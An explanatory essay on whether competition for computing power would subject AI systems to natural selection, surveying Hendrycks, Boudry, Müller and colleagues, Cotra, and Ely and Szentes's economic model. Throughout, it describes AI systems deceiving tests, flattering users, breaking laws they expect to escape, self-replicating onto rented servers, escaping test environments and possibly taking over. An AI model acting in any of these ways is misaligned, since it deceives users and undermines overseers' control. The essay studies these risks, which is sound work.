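# Competition among AI systems for computing power, and whether people would stay useful to them

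## The argument, step by step

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on computer chips, which need electricity, cooling and a building to house them. Somebody also has to replace the chips when they fail. *Compute* is the usual name for the chips' processing capacity, together with the power and buildings that keep them running. The supply at any one time is limited, and a chip that is busy with one model isn't available to another.

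Several biologists, economists and AI researchers think this scarcity could shape what AI systems become. When many systems compete for compute, the ones that gain more of it leave more copies. After enough rounds of copying, most of the systems in existence descend from good competitors, whatever their designers intended. For now this process depends on people, who make the chips, pay for the electricity and do the repairs. It is unclear how people would fare once machines could do all of that themselves.

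An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model. A *lineage* is a family of AI systems linked by copying, such as successive versions of one model that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or a training recipe.

### Six premises

The argument is easier to test in pieces:

1. Many AI systems exist, people or programs copy them, and the copies inherit the differences between them.
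2. Compute is limited.
3. Variants that gain more compute become more common.
4. Effort spent on people is effort not spent on gaining compute.
5. People are nonetheless worth serving while they supply chips, power, repair and legal permission.
6. Once machines make the hardware, that reason ends.

If all six hold, systems that spend nothing on people end up with nearly all the compute, and people lose whatever protection their services gave them.

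Evidence for one premise often does little to support the next. Whether AI development counts as selection (premises 1 and 3) is partly a conceptual question, though observing systems in use also helps answer it. Such observation is the best check on premise 4, because it can show which models companies and users copy, and why. Experiments with language-model agents, AI models that can run commands and take other actions on a computer, test whether systems copy themselves or try to acquire resources without being asked.

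Evolution experiments are further from the subject but give cleaner evidence. Experiments with self-copying programs show what premise 3 leads to when nobody is in charge, and experiments with living partners show whether dependence makes one partner keep helping the other, which is the hope in premise 5. Formal models can show when selection would favour systems that serve people, but they can't establish that a premise is true. Economic theory bears on whether people might still earn a living after premise 6 comes true. Engineers can assess the limits on compute and the human work that hardware still needs, and forecasters can estimate when that work might end.

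### Selection without any wish to survive

Premises 1 to 3 describe natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals differ.
- Differences in copying: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Inheritance: those rates run in families, so that parents who leave many offspring tend to have offspring who leave many.

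The inheritance condition requires more than family resemblance. If tone of voice made no difference to copying, a model could pass its tone on forever without any selection on it. Biologists still argue about whether the recipe covers every case, mostly because of drift (change through chance alone), but *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) reports that the field generally accepts it as a fair summary.

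Natural selection doesn't require genes. In AI, variation can come from training, and inheritance can come from reusing weights or a training recipe, or from training a new model on an old one's output. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, from one version of a model to the next. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) puts its length at three months to a year. A variant's fitness is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation, compared with its rivals.

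Suppose a data centre has room for 1,000 instances, and two lineages begin with 500 each. Each instance of lineage A earns enough in a round to pay for two successors. Each instance of lineage B earns the same amount but spends a quarter of it on services for people, which leaves enough for one and a half successors. After the first round, A could pay for 1,000 places and B for 750. The 1,000 available places go to the two lineages in proportion to the number each could pay for.

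| Round | Lineage A (nothing spent on people) | Lineage B (a quarter spent on people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 571 | 429 |
| 2 | 640 | 360 |
| 3 | 703 | 297 |
| 4 | 760 | 240 |
| 5 | 808 | 192 |

By round ten, A holds 947 of the 1,000 places. B never got worse at anything, and with unlimited chips it would have grown by half every round. It loses places only because the supply is fixed (premise 2) and A grows faster.

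No system in this table needs to want to survive, or to want anything. *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1990; published as a book chapter in 1991) describes an old example of this in software, a game called Core Wars in which hackers wrote programs that competed for a computer's memory. A successful program copied itself until its pattern filled most of the memory. In a later variant, VENUS, programs could mutate, and could run only where the surrounding memory held enough of a "resource" that arrived at a steady rate, like sunshine. Where the resource was plentiful, primitive self-copying programs, which had no real goals, emerged from a largely random start.

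So the argument mostly doesn't depend on whether a chatbot "really" has desires. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares AIs to lions and parasitic flukes, which behave as if they were maximizing their fitness without intending to.

The table leaves out who does the copying. A farmer who breeds cattle also practises selection, but the farmer picks the traits. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in *PNAS* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the open environment. We can call these breeder selection and open selection. The argument requires either open selection or breeders whose criteria have the same effect.

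Researchers disagree about how close AI is to open selection. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer a critic who agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how near it was. They argue partly that systems bred by humans could acquire the means to copy themselves and so come under open selection. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeding and open selection useful but object that nobody has yet tied it to anything a regulator could measure. Their objection seems fair, because without a measure the two sides can look at the same systems and disagree indefinitely about premises 1 and 3.

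Premise 4 is the one a newcomer should distrust most. It is built into the table, where B's services to people bring in nothing. In a market, customers usually pay for a model that helps them, and the money buys chips. If B's services brought in enough extra business to raise its successors from one and a half back to two, the table would stay at 500 each forever, and if they brought in a little more, B would win.

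Premise 4 still applies, but only to the good that a system does for people beyond what anyone notices and pays for, such as a safety check that no customer sees. Hendrycks adds that merely *appearing* useful can also sell a product, and may take fewer resources than being useful.

### Dependence and kindness

The hope in premise 5 is old. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than animals or plants. He thought usefulness to people had played the part among machines that natural selection played elsewhere, which is in effect breeder selection. He expected machines to become the superior race and people to become to them what the horse and the dog are to people.

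Butler thought that people would do well out of this. Machines would treat them kindly, because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". Machines would need people to feed them, mend them when sick, deliver their young and turn their corpses into new machines. This would hold only until the machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and he saw that people would be eager to help them do it. It is hard to know how seriously to take him, since the letter is full of jokes and closes by demanding that every machine be destroyed.

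The weak point is Butler's own comparison. People depend on sheep, but they also eat them. Butler saw the difficulty and replied that machines could not eat people, and that meat-eating had in any case added to animals' happiness on balance. But dependence only gives a shepherd a reason to keep the flock going, which falls well short of a reason to be kind to any particular sheep.

Butler's reasoning runs together several claims that can come apart:

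- *Need.* AI systems need people: their lineages would shrink or stop if people stopped maintaining them.
- *Usefulness.* People are useful to AI systems: something that people do is worth what it costs, even if a machine could do it too.
- *Advantage.* A system that treats people well gains on its rivals by doing so.
- *Survival.* People continue to exist.

The argument fails most easily at the step from need to advantage. Suppose that one crew of technicians keeps the data centre in the table running. Both lineages would stop if the crew left, so both strictly need people. Suppose also that lineage B's spending goes to a clinic that keeps the technicians healthy. Fewer of them fall ill, there are fewer power cuts, and all 1,000 instances run better. A and B benefit in the same proportion, but only B has paid for the clinic. Multiplying both lineages' successors by the same number leaves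 their shares unchanged, so B dwindles as before.

Worse, once B is gone, nobody pays for the clinic, and A is left with a sick crew and more power cuts. This is bad for A too, but selection favors whatever succeeds now, even if it does harm later.

A crew that repaired B's machines first would rescue B. This is an example of *targeting*, in which people give repairs, money or hardware preferentially to the AI systems that have benefited them. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model of targeting, selection favours no helpful behaviour when people help all lineages equally. Premise 5 therefore needs rewording, because serving people may benefit AI systems as a whole even if no single lineage gains by doing it. The premise supports Butler's conclusion only if people can tell which systems have helped them and act on that knowledge. Paying customers already do this to some extent, for benefits they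 can see.

The other claims can also hold separately. People could be useful to AI systems without being necessary, since a robot-run power station might still hire a human electrician who cost less than another robot. People could also survive where no AI lineage gains by treating them well. In the same model, if AI lineages cannot repair themselves, a fall in the human population shrinks the AI population too, and this keeps people from dying out. The reverse can also happen in the model, with selection favouring some helpful behaviour but too little to stop human numbers from falling.

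### When machines make the hardware

Butler's proviso about reproductive organs is premise 6, and later writers have taken it more seriously than he did. Farmer and Belin did not yet consider the computer viruses of 1990 "self-sufficient life forms", since they needed people to create them, but pointed out that many natural organisms cannot live without other organisms either. They expected a period of symbiosis, in which people redesign artificial organisms to the advantage of both, and then tools that modify their own designs. Competition with people might follow. Hendrycks's version also depends on machines ceasing to need people. He argues that even selfish humans still depend heavily on other humans, while AIs might eventually depend on nobody.

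"Machines making machines" is an ambiguous phrase, however. Farmer and Belin thought the world was already coming close to it, citing the Macintosh computer, which came from factories with "virtually no human intervention". But a factory that assembles computers still needs chips, metals and electricity, and in 1990 a great many people worked to produce them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on whether AI systems could take over the world, proposed a much stricter test in January 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines a *self-sufficient AI* population as a set of AI systems, and the physical infrastructure that supports them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population will more likely than not exist within ten years.

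The systems would have to do a great deal to meet this definition. Just to keep running, they would have to operate robots that maintained the power supply and the buildings, and replace whatever wore out. They could add copies for a while by making their software more efficient, but Cotra expects those savings to run out. This is also the best short argument for premise 2. After that, they would need more hardware to grow, so they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

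The test depends on both what machines can do and what they actually do. If AI systems could run power plants but people still ran the plants, the population might fail the test.

Even meeting this strict test would not quite establish premise 6. Premise 5 listed legal permission among the things that people supply, and factories can't produce it. Machines that build their own chips would still have a reason to stay on good terms with people wherever people can enforce laws about who may own land, run a power plant or copy a model. People might also be useful enough to hire even after they were no longer needed.

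AI systems can stop benefiting from treating people well long before they become self-sufficient. In Lo and Zhao's model, this happens once they can do enough of their own repair relative to what people offer, even if people reward helpful systems with perfect accuracy. People might also lose control early. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and hold it, while people still did key physical jobs for them. She expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, robots do much of the labour, a few people still do scattered tasks along the supply chain, and it isn't clear how replaceable those people are.

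## Conceptual arguments: is AI development natural selection?

Taken alone, premises 1 and 3 are hard to deny, because developers build new models out of old ones and some models get copied far more than others. Dogs are also bred from earlier dogs, some far more than others, and most dogs are friendly. We can't predict what kind of creature to expect from Lewontin's three conditions alone, and most of the dispute is about what else matters.

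### Competition among firms and armies

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, gives the fullest argument that selection will turn AI systems against human interests. He claims that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything.

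He expects competition to subject AI to natural selection. In his account, firms hand work to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and faster than staff. Somebody checks the output at first, but after months without a correction the checks look like a waste of money, so the firm drops them. Later it replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones, and an agent with an open-ended job may need a bank account or the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back lose business to less cautious competitors, and armies face the same pressure from rival states.

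Rules of conduct then become a handicap. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent has every option the law-abiding agent has, plus illegal ones it expects to get away with. It may seldom use these, but it does better when it uses them. Other firms copy the successful design, and the stricter rule becomes rarer even though no one decided to abolish it.

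Hendrycks also thinks this selection will be strong. He expects plenty of variation because different users want different agents. The speed of selection depends on the number of generations, and he imagines AI generations that last minutes. But Lo and Zhao put a training-deployment cycle at three months to a year, which allows between ten and forty generations in a decade. Generations as short as Hendrycks imagines would require AI systems to modify and release one another with no people involved.

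He also points to history. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves and that nobody fully understands, because those systems perform better. This is decent evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but not that anything has selected for selfishness.

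His best example of a selfish trait is more mundane. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is embedded in a company's daily operations, the company will probably keep the second one longer.

Animals often help each other, and Hendrycks asks whether AIs would help people for any of the same biological reasons. Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer in return (he notes that we have no strong reciprocal relationship with ravens). Animals also help relatives, who share their genes, but an AI system would not spread its own information by preserving humans. AIs might well evolve to cooperate with each other and leave people out.

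He is more hopeful about remedies that people would have to build:

- incentives that reward good conduct and punish bad;
- something like a conscience, meaning norms that developers build into an agent's own motivations;
- institutions in which cooperative agents band together against any agent that tries to exploit the rest.

The conscience looks like the weakest of these by his own reasoning. If it ever stops an agent from doing something profitable, it puts that agent at a disadvantage, and selection will gradually remove it like any other disadvantage. It could last only if incentives and institutions made agents without a conscience do worse.

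### Darwinian spaces and dog breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but argue that Hendrycks uses the term in two senses. They say he applies it to AI using a minimal definition that includes selective breeding as well as evolution in the wild, but his argument that it produces selfishness relies on what happens when nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

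They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treated being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In his "Darwinian spaces", each evolving population has a position along several dimensions, such as how accurately traits get copied, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Some populations are close to the standard examples of Darwinian evolution, while others are marginal, like empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction.

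AI development differs from the textbook case in several ways:

| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Mutation and recombination, mostly in small steps | Engineers' deliberate changes, including complete redesigns |
| Whom a variant inherits from | A small number of parents | Many sources, including rival companies |
| What decides which variants get copied | An environment with no aims | People with aims and some foresight |

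Boudry and Friederich think the last row matters most. People created many breeds of dog by choosing meek and obedient animals and killing the aggressive ones or stopping them from breeding. Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction were all present, but the result was close to the opposite of selfishness. They argue that AI systems are in a similar position because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. OpenAI built GPT-5, for example, and it did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild.

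They note that AI systems "domesticated" in this sense can still be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The result depends on what the breeder wants, so domestication is reassuring only if the breeder wants something good.

Boudry and Friederich also concede that Hendrycks's fears would apply if AI systems went *feral*, as domesticated animals do when they escape human control and choose their own mates again. Feral AI systems would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Even then, Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection would be blind for long, because a very intelligent system might plan its own evolution. But planning doesn't seem enough to end selection. Companies plan too, and they still go bankrupt when a competitor plans better. As long as several planners compete for limited compute, selection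 among them continues.

### What makes AI evolvable

Müller and colleagues renewed the warning in April 2026, in the *PNAS* paper that distinguishes breeder selection from open selection. They call AI *evolvable* when its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. Much of what they describe is familiar breeder selection, in which developers generate many versions of a prompt or a model, test them and keep the best. They worry that some recent methods are moving towards open selection.

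Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the new version is better or interestingly different. Since the agents write code, an improved agent may also be better at improving agents. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still choose the coding tests, which largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right about this system, but people no longer write the variants and now control only the tests, so a good deal depends on how well the tests capture what people want.

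AI systems can also inherit what earlier systems learned. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscle he built through work, but a developer can copy a model along with everything it learned in further training. This inheritance of acquired traits is called *Lamarckian*. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the word for learned improvements that later models or agents inherit, and keeps "Darwinian" for selection among existing variants. It adds another category, agent-directed evolution, in which an agent itself decides how much effort to put into searching for improvements.

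Lamarckian inheritance makes AI evolution faster, which is partly why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are worried. But it also helps AI developers, who can try to train away a trait they dislike and pass on the correction, whereas a dog breeder has to wait for a litter without it.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, sets out their objection to the dog analogy. Breeders selected animals for traits that didn't affect whether people could control them, such as coat colour. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which makes the systems better at deceiving people and escaping from them.

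Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed grandmasters and are no harder to control than they ever were. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is a poor one, however, because a chess program can only output moves, so its skill gives it no way to resist anybody. A coding agent is skilled at operating computers, which is also the skill it would need to copy itself somewhere else. Boudry is still right to distinguish being able to escape from having a reason to, but a badly worded task might be enough to give an agent a reason.

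Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also compare attempts at control to antibiotics. A drug that kills most of the bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and a safeguard that catches most self-copying programs would leave the ones that can evade it. They conclude that people must keep central control over the reproduction of AI, and that this control, in the institute's words, "needs to be absolute and complete". It is hard to see how people could now gain such control over models whose weights anyone can download. If imperfect control does breed resistance, there is little reason for confidence in the measures that governments could realistically take.

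### The exchange of July 2026

In July, *PNAS* published a commentary by Boudry and a reply to it. The two sides disagreed about how near open selection might be and about how to act while that remains unknown.

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that caution also does harm. He blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution where fossil fuels replaced nuclear power. He accepts that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

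They also disagreed about testing. Müller and colleagues pointed out that people can judge a complicated AI system only by its behaviour, so tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry replied that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. That is true, but his own paper with Friederich mentions that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. A bad potato plant also poisons relatively few people before somebody notices, whereas a company may run a great many copies of a flawed model at once.

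Boudry argues that a language model only appears to deceive. In biology, a deceiver benefits, as when a moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more offspring, even though it has no idea what it is doing. He thinks a deployed language model doesn't benefit in this way, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

The moth example seems to help Boudry's opponents. If some variants of a model happened to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, developers would copy them and discard the variants that misbehaved in tests. No variant would need a selfish motive to begin with. Boudry accepts that evolution can produce deception without intention, but says it would take many generations in which deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones. At present, he says, companies retrain systems that they catch deceiving people. Retraining works against only the deception that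 companies detect.

He also writes that language models will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay pointed to agents running on OpenAI models that had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident counts against the view of AI as passive, since a system that waits for instructions can still do a lot of damage once it has them. But an escape would lead to evolution only if the escaped copies persisted and left modified successors.

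A week after the reply, Rana and Singh proposed a way to make the argument less dependent on intuition. An assessor would check an AI system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

- it can copy itself or start new instances;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- it has some means of producing variants, such as rewriting its own code;
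- something selects among the variants, for example test scores, sales or success at evading controls;
- it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots and so on.

They also propose that developers keep records of each system's ancestry and meet fixed conditions before release. For instance, an agent could not acquire cloud computing on its own, and the developer would have to be able to revoke any variant.

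An inspector could look for these properties, which is a real improvement. The property about selection is too broad, though, because it lists sales alongside evasion of controls. An office assistant that sells well would count, as would a program that survives by hiding, so the distinction Boudry cares about, between breeder and open selection, is lost. Rana and Singh also don't say how much of each property is too much.

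### Drives that come from users

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) doubts that language models have anything like an animal's drives. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or they die, so natural selection has given them internal mechanisms that steer them away from harm before it kills them. He calls these "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. He argues that language models have no drive to preserve themselves, dominate or compete for resources, because they produce outputs for people and take their goals from users' prompts.

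If that is right, selection for usefulness should produce compliant systems, because people will run a model again if it does what they ask. This is a purer form of the domestication argument, and it describes today's chatbots fairly well.

Heylighen's argument is less reassuring about the future than he suggests. On his own account, animals have a drive to survive because natural selection eliminated those that were bad at surviving. That explanation doesn't depend on cells or hunger. If AI lineages had to obtain their own electricity and chips or disappear, selection could give them substitutes for hunger, such as a habit of avoiding anything that tends to precede a shutdown. His argument about where current models get their goals therefore doesn't show what open selection would do to their descendants.

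### Who is the breeder?

A shepherd who breeds a sheepdog chooses the parents and then lives with the dog. With AI, these roles are split among different people. A developer decides what to train, an employer decides what to buy, the employees have to use it, and people who never chose it may suffer from its mistakes. Even if everyone who makes a choice chooses sensibly, the result may be one that nobody wanted.

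Boudry quotes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who similarly argue that even if an AI company selects for docility, platforms that use its models may select for whatever keeps people's attention or gets past a filter, and adversaries may select for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always had many breeders. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops with no central plan, and dogs diverged because people wanted different things from them.

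Different tastes protect people only against traits that people disagree about. Dog breeders disagreed about size and coat, but hardly any of them wanted a dog that bit its owner. AI companies also disagree about many things, but nearly all of them need revenue, so a trait that raises revenue at every company will spread across the industry, even if the products look different.

Boudry compares harmful but profitable AI to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He says the harm comes from human intentions, such as making a profit, and not from blind evolution. This is a good answer to Hendrycks's claim about how selfishness arises, but it gives almost no reason to expect that AI will serve people well. The tobacco plant is thoroughly domesticated, and generations of buyers chose cigarettes freely, yet cigarettes harmed them.

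Markets sometimes select for what is good for people. Hendrycks himself describes how users abandoned the Internet Explorer browser because it was slow and insecure, while rivals copied the better features of Chrome. Boudry and Friederich discuss aviation, where airlines compete for passengers and flying has become much safer. Passengers care about crashes, investigators find out what went wrong, and an airline at fault can lose its reputation or its business. For example, security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Regulators also push airlines to be safer.

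Buyers' choices reward safety when buyers can see a failure, trace it to a product and hold the seller responsible. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aeroplanes because it has many uses and its workings are opaque, but they don't think either difficulty would create selection for selfishness. They may be right, but both difficulties make it harder for a buyer to tell a helpful system from one that only seems helpful.

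An equation by George Price, which Hendrycks also relies on, makes it easier to see what a conscientious breeder would have to do. It gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *W*

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, *W* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is how far its successors differ from it in the trait. Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. E means an average over all individuals. The covariance term is selection, and the other term is any change in the trait as it is passed on, including change from deliberate retraining. The equation has no term for who or what did the selecting. Hendrycks can therefore treat breeding as a kind of natural selection, while Boudry and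 Friederich can accept the mathematics and still expect a breeder to reverse the result.

Suppose half of all instances flatter their users. Buyers enjoy it, so a flattering instance leaves 1.2 successors on average and a blunt one leaves 1. The covariance between flattery and number of successors is 0.05, and the average number of successors is 1.1. Dividing the covariance by the average gives an increase of about 4.5 percentage points, so the flatterers' share rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one generation.

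Now suppose the developers catch one in ten of the flatterers' successors and retrain them to be blunt. This takes about 5.5 percentage points off the share flatterers would otherwise have had, leaving it slightly lower than before, at 49%. If the developers keep retraining at the same rate, the share eventually settles at 40%. To eliminate flattery, they would have to catch at least one in six of the flatterers' successors every generation.

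Domestication can therefore outweigh market pressure, even if it is imperfect. But developers have to recognise the trait and give up the sales it would have brought. A company that does this alone will lose customers to one that doesn't, unless customers or the law also punish flattery.

### One power to stop the competition

In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described futures in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He argued that, under certain conditions, the only possible remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change the "fitness function" of future intelligent life, meaning the rule that determines which forms multiply.

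In the previous section's example of two lineages, a world authority could tax lineage A by a quarter and spend the money on people. A could then pay for only one and a half successors per instance, the same as B, instead of two, and B would stop falling behind.

The tax would have to reach every lineage. If lineages beyond the authority's control held a tenth of the places, still paid for two successors each, and could compete for the remaining places, they would hold more than half after eight rounds. The authority would need to cut them off from chips and electricity, or find and close the data centres that ran them.

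These powers would be hard to exercise. Armies as well as companies would have to submit to them, and a government that suspected a rival of cheating would be tempted to cheat first. Inspectors would need reliable records of who had copied what. The authority would also need some way to measure whether a system really benefited people, since a tax break based on appearances would favor systems that were good at appearing beneficial, whether or not they were. It would have to keep working indefinitely, because selection would resume as soon as it stopped. An authority with this much power might itself treat people badly, and no rival would be left to replace it.

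Coordination does not require a world government. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* uses the word *singleton* broadly enough to include a world in which all advanced societies have come to share the same basic values. A single moral code could also provide coordination if it spread everywhere and enforced itself, for example through a rule that agents give preferential treatment to others that follow it. Such a code would work much like targeting, with AI systems as well as people giving the rewards. Followers would have to be able to detect cheats. The code would also have to require treating people well, and one that AI systems worked out only among themselves might not.

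## Formal models of selection among machines that make machines

In his April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hendrycks for a model. He noted that evolutionary biology and economics have many models, and he could not see why anyone would reach such extreme conclusions without one. He wanted the model to reflect that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, so AIs should evolve to please people. He also wanted it to include the principal-agent contracts that people can give AIs, which reward a worker for results when nobody can watch the work itself.

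Within six months, two economists had drafted a formal model. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) describe an economy in which people end up with nothing, even though the machines work for them, buyers choose freely and owners can unplug any machine they like. Cowen (2023) wrote of an early draft that "we finally have a model", in a Marginal Revolution post with the same title.

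### An economy of self-copying machines

The economy uses hardware and electricity to produce new hardware and goods for people. Hardware lasts one round, and the supply of electricity never grows. People own the firms and the electricity, and they spend what they earn on goods.

Suppose that 100 machines share the electricity and make 200 units of output a round. A hundred units replace the worn-out machines, and people consume the other hundred. Adding machines leaves less electricity for each. With 300 machines, each makes one unit, which replaces the machine and leaves nothing over. (These numbers come from an invented formula, in which *H* machines make 4*H*/(1 + *H*/100) units. People do best with exactly 100 machines.)

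Software determines how each machine divides its output. A machine of type *h* turns its first *h* units of output into new machines, loads its own software onto them, and makes goods with the rest. The ideal machine has *h* = 1, meaning it replaces itself and then works for people.

Ely and Szentes assume that people decide how much electricity each machine gets, which they regard as close to a best case for humans. They then ask which economies are stable, meaning that a few altered machines can't outgrow the normal ones, and find that the answer depends on what buyers can see.

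If buyers know exactly what each machine's software will do, a greedy machine with *h* = 1.1 has its own price, which can be zero. Its owner would pay one unit of goods for electricity (the going rate in the example) and get back 0.9 units of goods, plus 1.1 machines that nobody will buy. The owner would lose 0.1 units by running the machine, so the owner leaves it switched off and it has no descendants.

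Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy can be stable under these conditions, but only at some prices. If buyers paid as much for greedy machines as for ideal ones, an owner would break even on either kind, and the greedy ones would spread. A high or low price for greedy machines can be self-fulfilling, because a greedy machine's value depends on what buyers will later pay for its offspring. So a market can control the machines if they are transparent, but it won't necessarily do so.

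If buyers can't tell the machines apart, every machine sells at the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. Any machine with *h* above 1 then leaves more copies than the norm.

If one machine in a million makes 1.01 copies of itself each round, perhaps because of a copying error, while the others make one, there will be fewer than three machines of the new variant after 100 rounds. The variant will make up 1% of all machines only after about 930 rounds, and half after about 1,390 (the logarithm of a million divided by the logarithm of 1.01). Owners of the variant have no particular reason to complain, since each machine's total output is the same as any other's, with a slightly larger share of it being new machines.

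The only stable economy in this case makes nothing but machines. In the example it has 300 of them, each with enough electricity for exactly one copy, so even the greediest variant can't grow faster than the rest. Electricity and machines are both worth nothing. Butler overlooked that machines can depend on people without people benefiting. This case is extreme because the machines can't run without electricity that people own, and people get nothing for it.

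The proof shows which economies could last, but not how one would turn into another. A world full of 1.01 machines would not in itself be a disaster. If owners scrapped the surplus machines, people would get 0.99 units of goods per machine instead of one. People would be ruined only if new variants kept appearing that made even more machines and fewer goods, or if hardware piled up.

### Why better measurement doesn't save the market

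Ely and Szentes think the most realistic case is one in which buyers have partial information. Before buying a machine, a buyer gets an imperfect reading of how many copies the machine's parent made. They prove that if the reading contains any error, however small, the only stable economy is again the one that makes nothing but machines.

To see why, suppose buyers destroy a machine's offspring whenever its reading is too high for an ideal machine to have produced. This is the harshest rule that never punishes an ideal machine. Suppose also that the error never exceeds 0.1 of a copy, and that errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. Ideal machines then give readings between 0.9 and 1.1. A variant that makes 1.01 copies gives a reading above 1.1 only when the error is greater than 0.09, which seldom happens.

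| Copies the variant makes | Advantage over the norm | Chance that buyers catch it | Average number of copies that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.01 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.00095 |

A deviation one tenth the size brings one tenth of the advantage but only one hundredth of the risk, so cheating by a small enough amount always gives a net advantage. A variant leaves at least *h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) favourably treated copies, where *a* is the largest possible error and *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is below *x*. This product equals 1 when *h* is 1. It exceeds 1 when *h* rises slightly, because errors close to the limit almost never occur and *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) therefore barely falls.

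Better measurement slows the spread of the fastest-growing variant, an effect the theorem leaves out. With errors of up to 0.1, that variant would need about 2,800 rounds to go from one in a million to equal numbers. With errors of up to 0.01, it would need about 276,000. Whether that is long enough depends on how many years a round takes, but a society might reasonably treat the two cases very differently.

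The theorem also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely and larger ones were impossible, buyers would catch the 1.01 variant 5% of the time, which is more than enough to cancel its 1% advantage. But such a sharp cut-off seems unusual. Many real measurement errors look more like a bell curve, which has no largest error, so no reading can prove that a machine is the variant. The result therefore doesn't rest on a contrived assumption, but the phrase "however precise the signal" is a little too strong.

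### What else carries the result

The conclusion depends most on the assumption that a machine loads its own software onto the hardware it makes. Today, factories make chips with no AI model on them, and people decide later what to run. Under that arrangement, an AI that persuaded its owner to build too many chips would have no guarantee that its descendants would run on them. Its greed could still waste resources, but the AI would pass that trait on less directly.

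Software can already do part of this without making any hardware. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, a 2026 paper, describes a program called EternalSeedBox that rents commercial servers with Bitcoin and starts new instances of itself on them. It still depends on people or companies willing to rent out their servers. Ely and Szentes also have in mind a looser kind of copying, in which companies use AI to train and promote more AI.

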